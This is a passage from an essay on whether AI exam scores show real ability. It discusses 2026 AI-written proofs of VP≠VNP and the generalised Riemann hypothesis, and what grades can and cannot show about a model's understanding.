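The best evidence against the suspicion that models only recall solutions comes from outside exams. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc, and in larger tables too they differ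 only in their signs. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. According to the conjecture, no such method exists for the permanent.

Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives the same form of bound with exponent 5/4. Either bound is enough to rule out polynomial growth, because a fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and c(log n)^(5/4) eventually exceeds k log n for every k.

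No model could have memorised a solution, because none existed. Lenient grading cannot explain the success either, because both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. On the same day, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas, which they verified and simplified.

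A model with such results may still have odd gaps elsewhere. A person who proves a famous theorem can almost certainly pass a first-year exam in the same field and explain the proof to a colleague. For a model, each of these abilities would have to be observed separately, because it is unclear whether its skills go together as a person's do.

Having a correct proof is also different from understanding it. Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Afterwards, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves. An examiner could apply the same standard to a model by asking it for the main idea, a simpler case, or the step that fails if one assumption is missing.

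### Which claims the evidence supports

A good score on a new exam, with one attempt per question and careful grading, is evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, and the critics' findings do not contradict this. Sühr and colleagues are right that the score does not automatically measure a human trait, but an instructor who wants to know whether a chatbot can pass the course does not need the score to measure one.

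Researchers who claim that the model can also do related work need to test it on that work. If the exam is supposed to show that a model can design a control system, for example, they should have it design one. The Potemkin study shows that models of 2024 and early 2025 could define a concept correctly and still use it incorrectly. It does not show how much worse they were than students, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

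A grade is not enough to support the stronger claim that a model understands a subject as a student does, because two test takers can earn the same total with very different errors. Researchers would have to compare the model's errors with students' errors question by question, ideally using students at a similar level. Kortemeyer found both beginners' misconceptions and mistakes unlike a student's in ChatGPT's answers, so its score of 47% doesn't settle whether it understands the subject as a student does.

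The proofs of 2026 show that language models can do more than reproduce what they have read. But a model may still have passed a particular exam by reproducing the master solution, if both were online before the model was trained.
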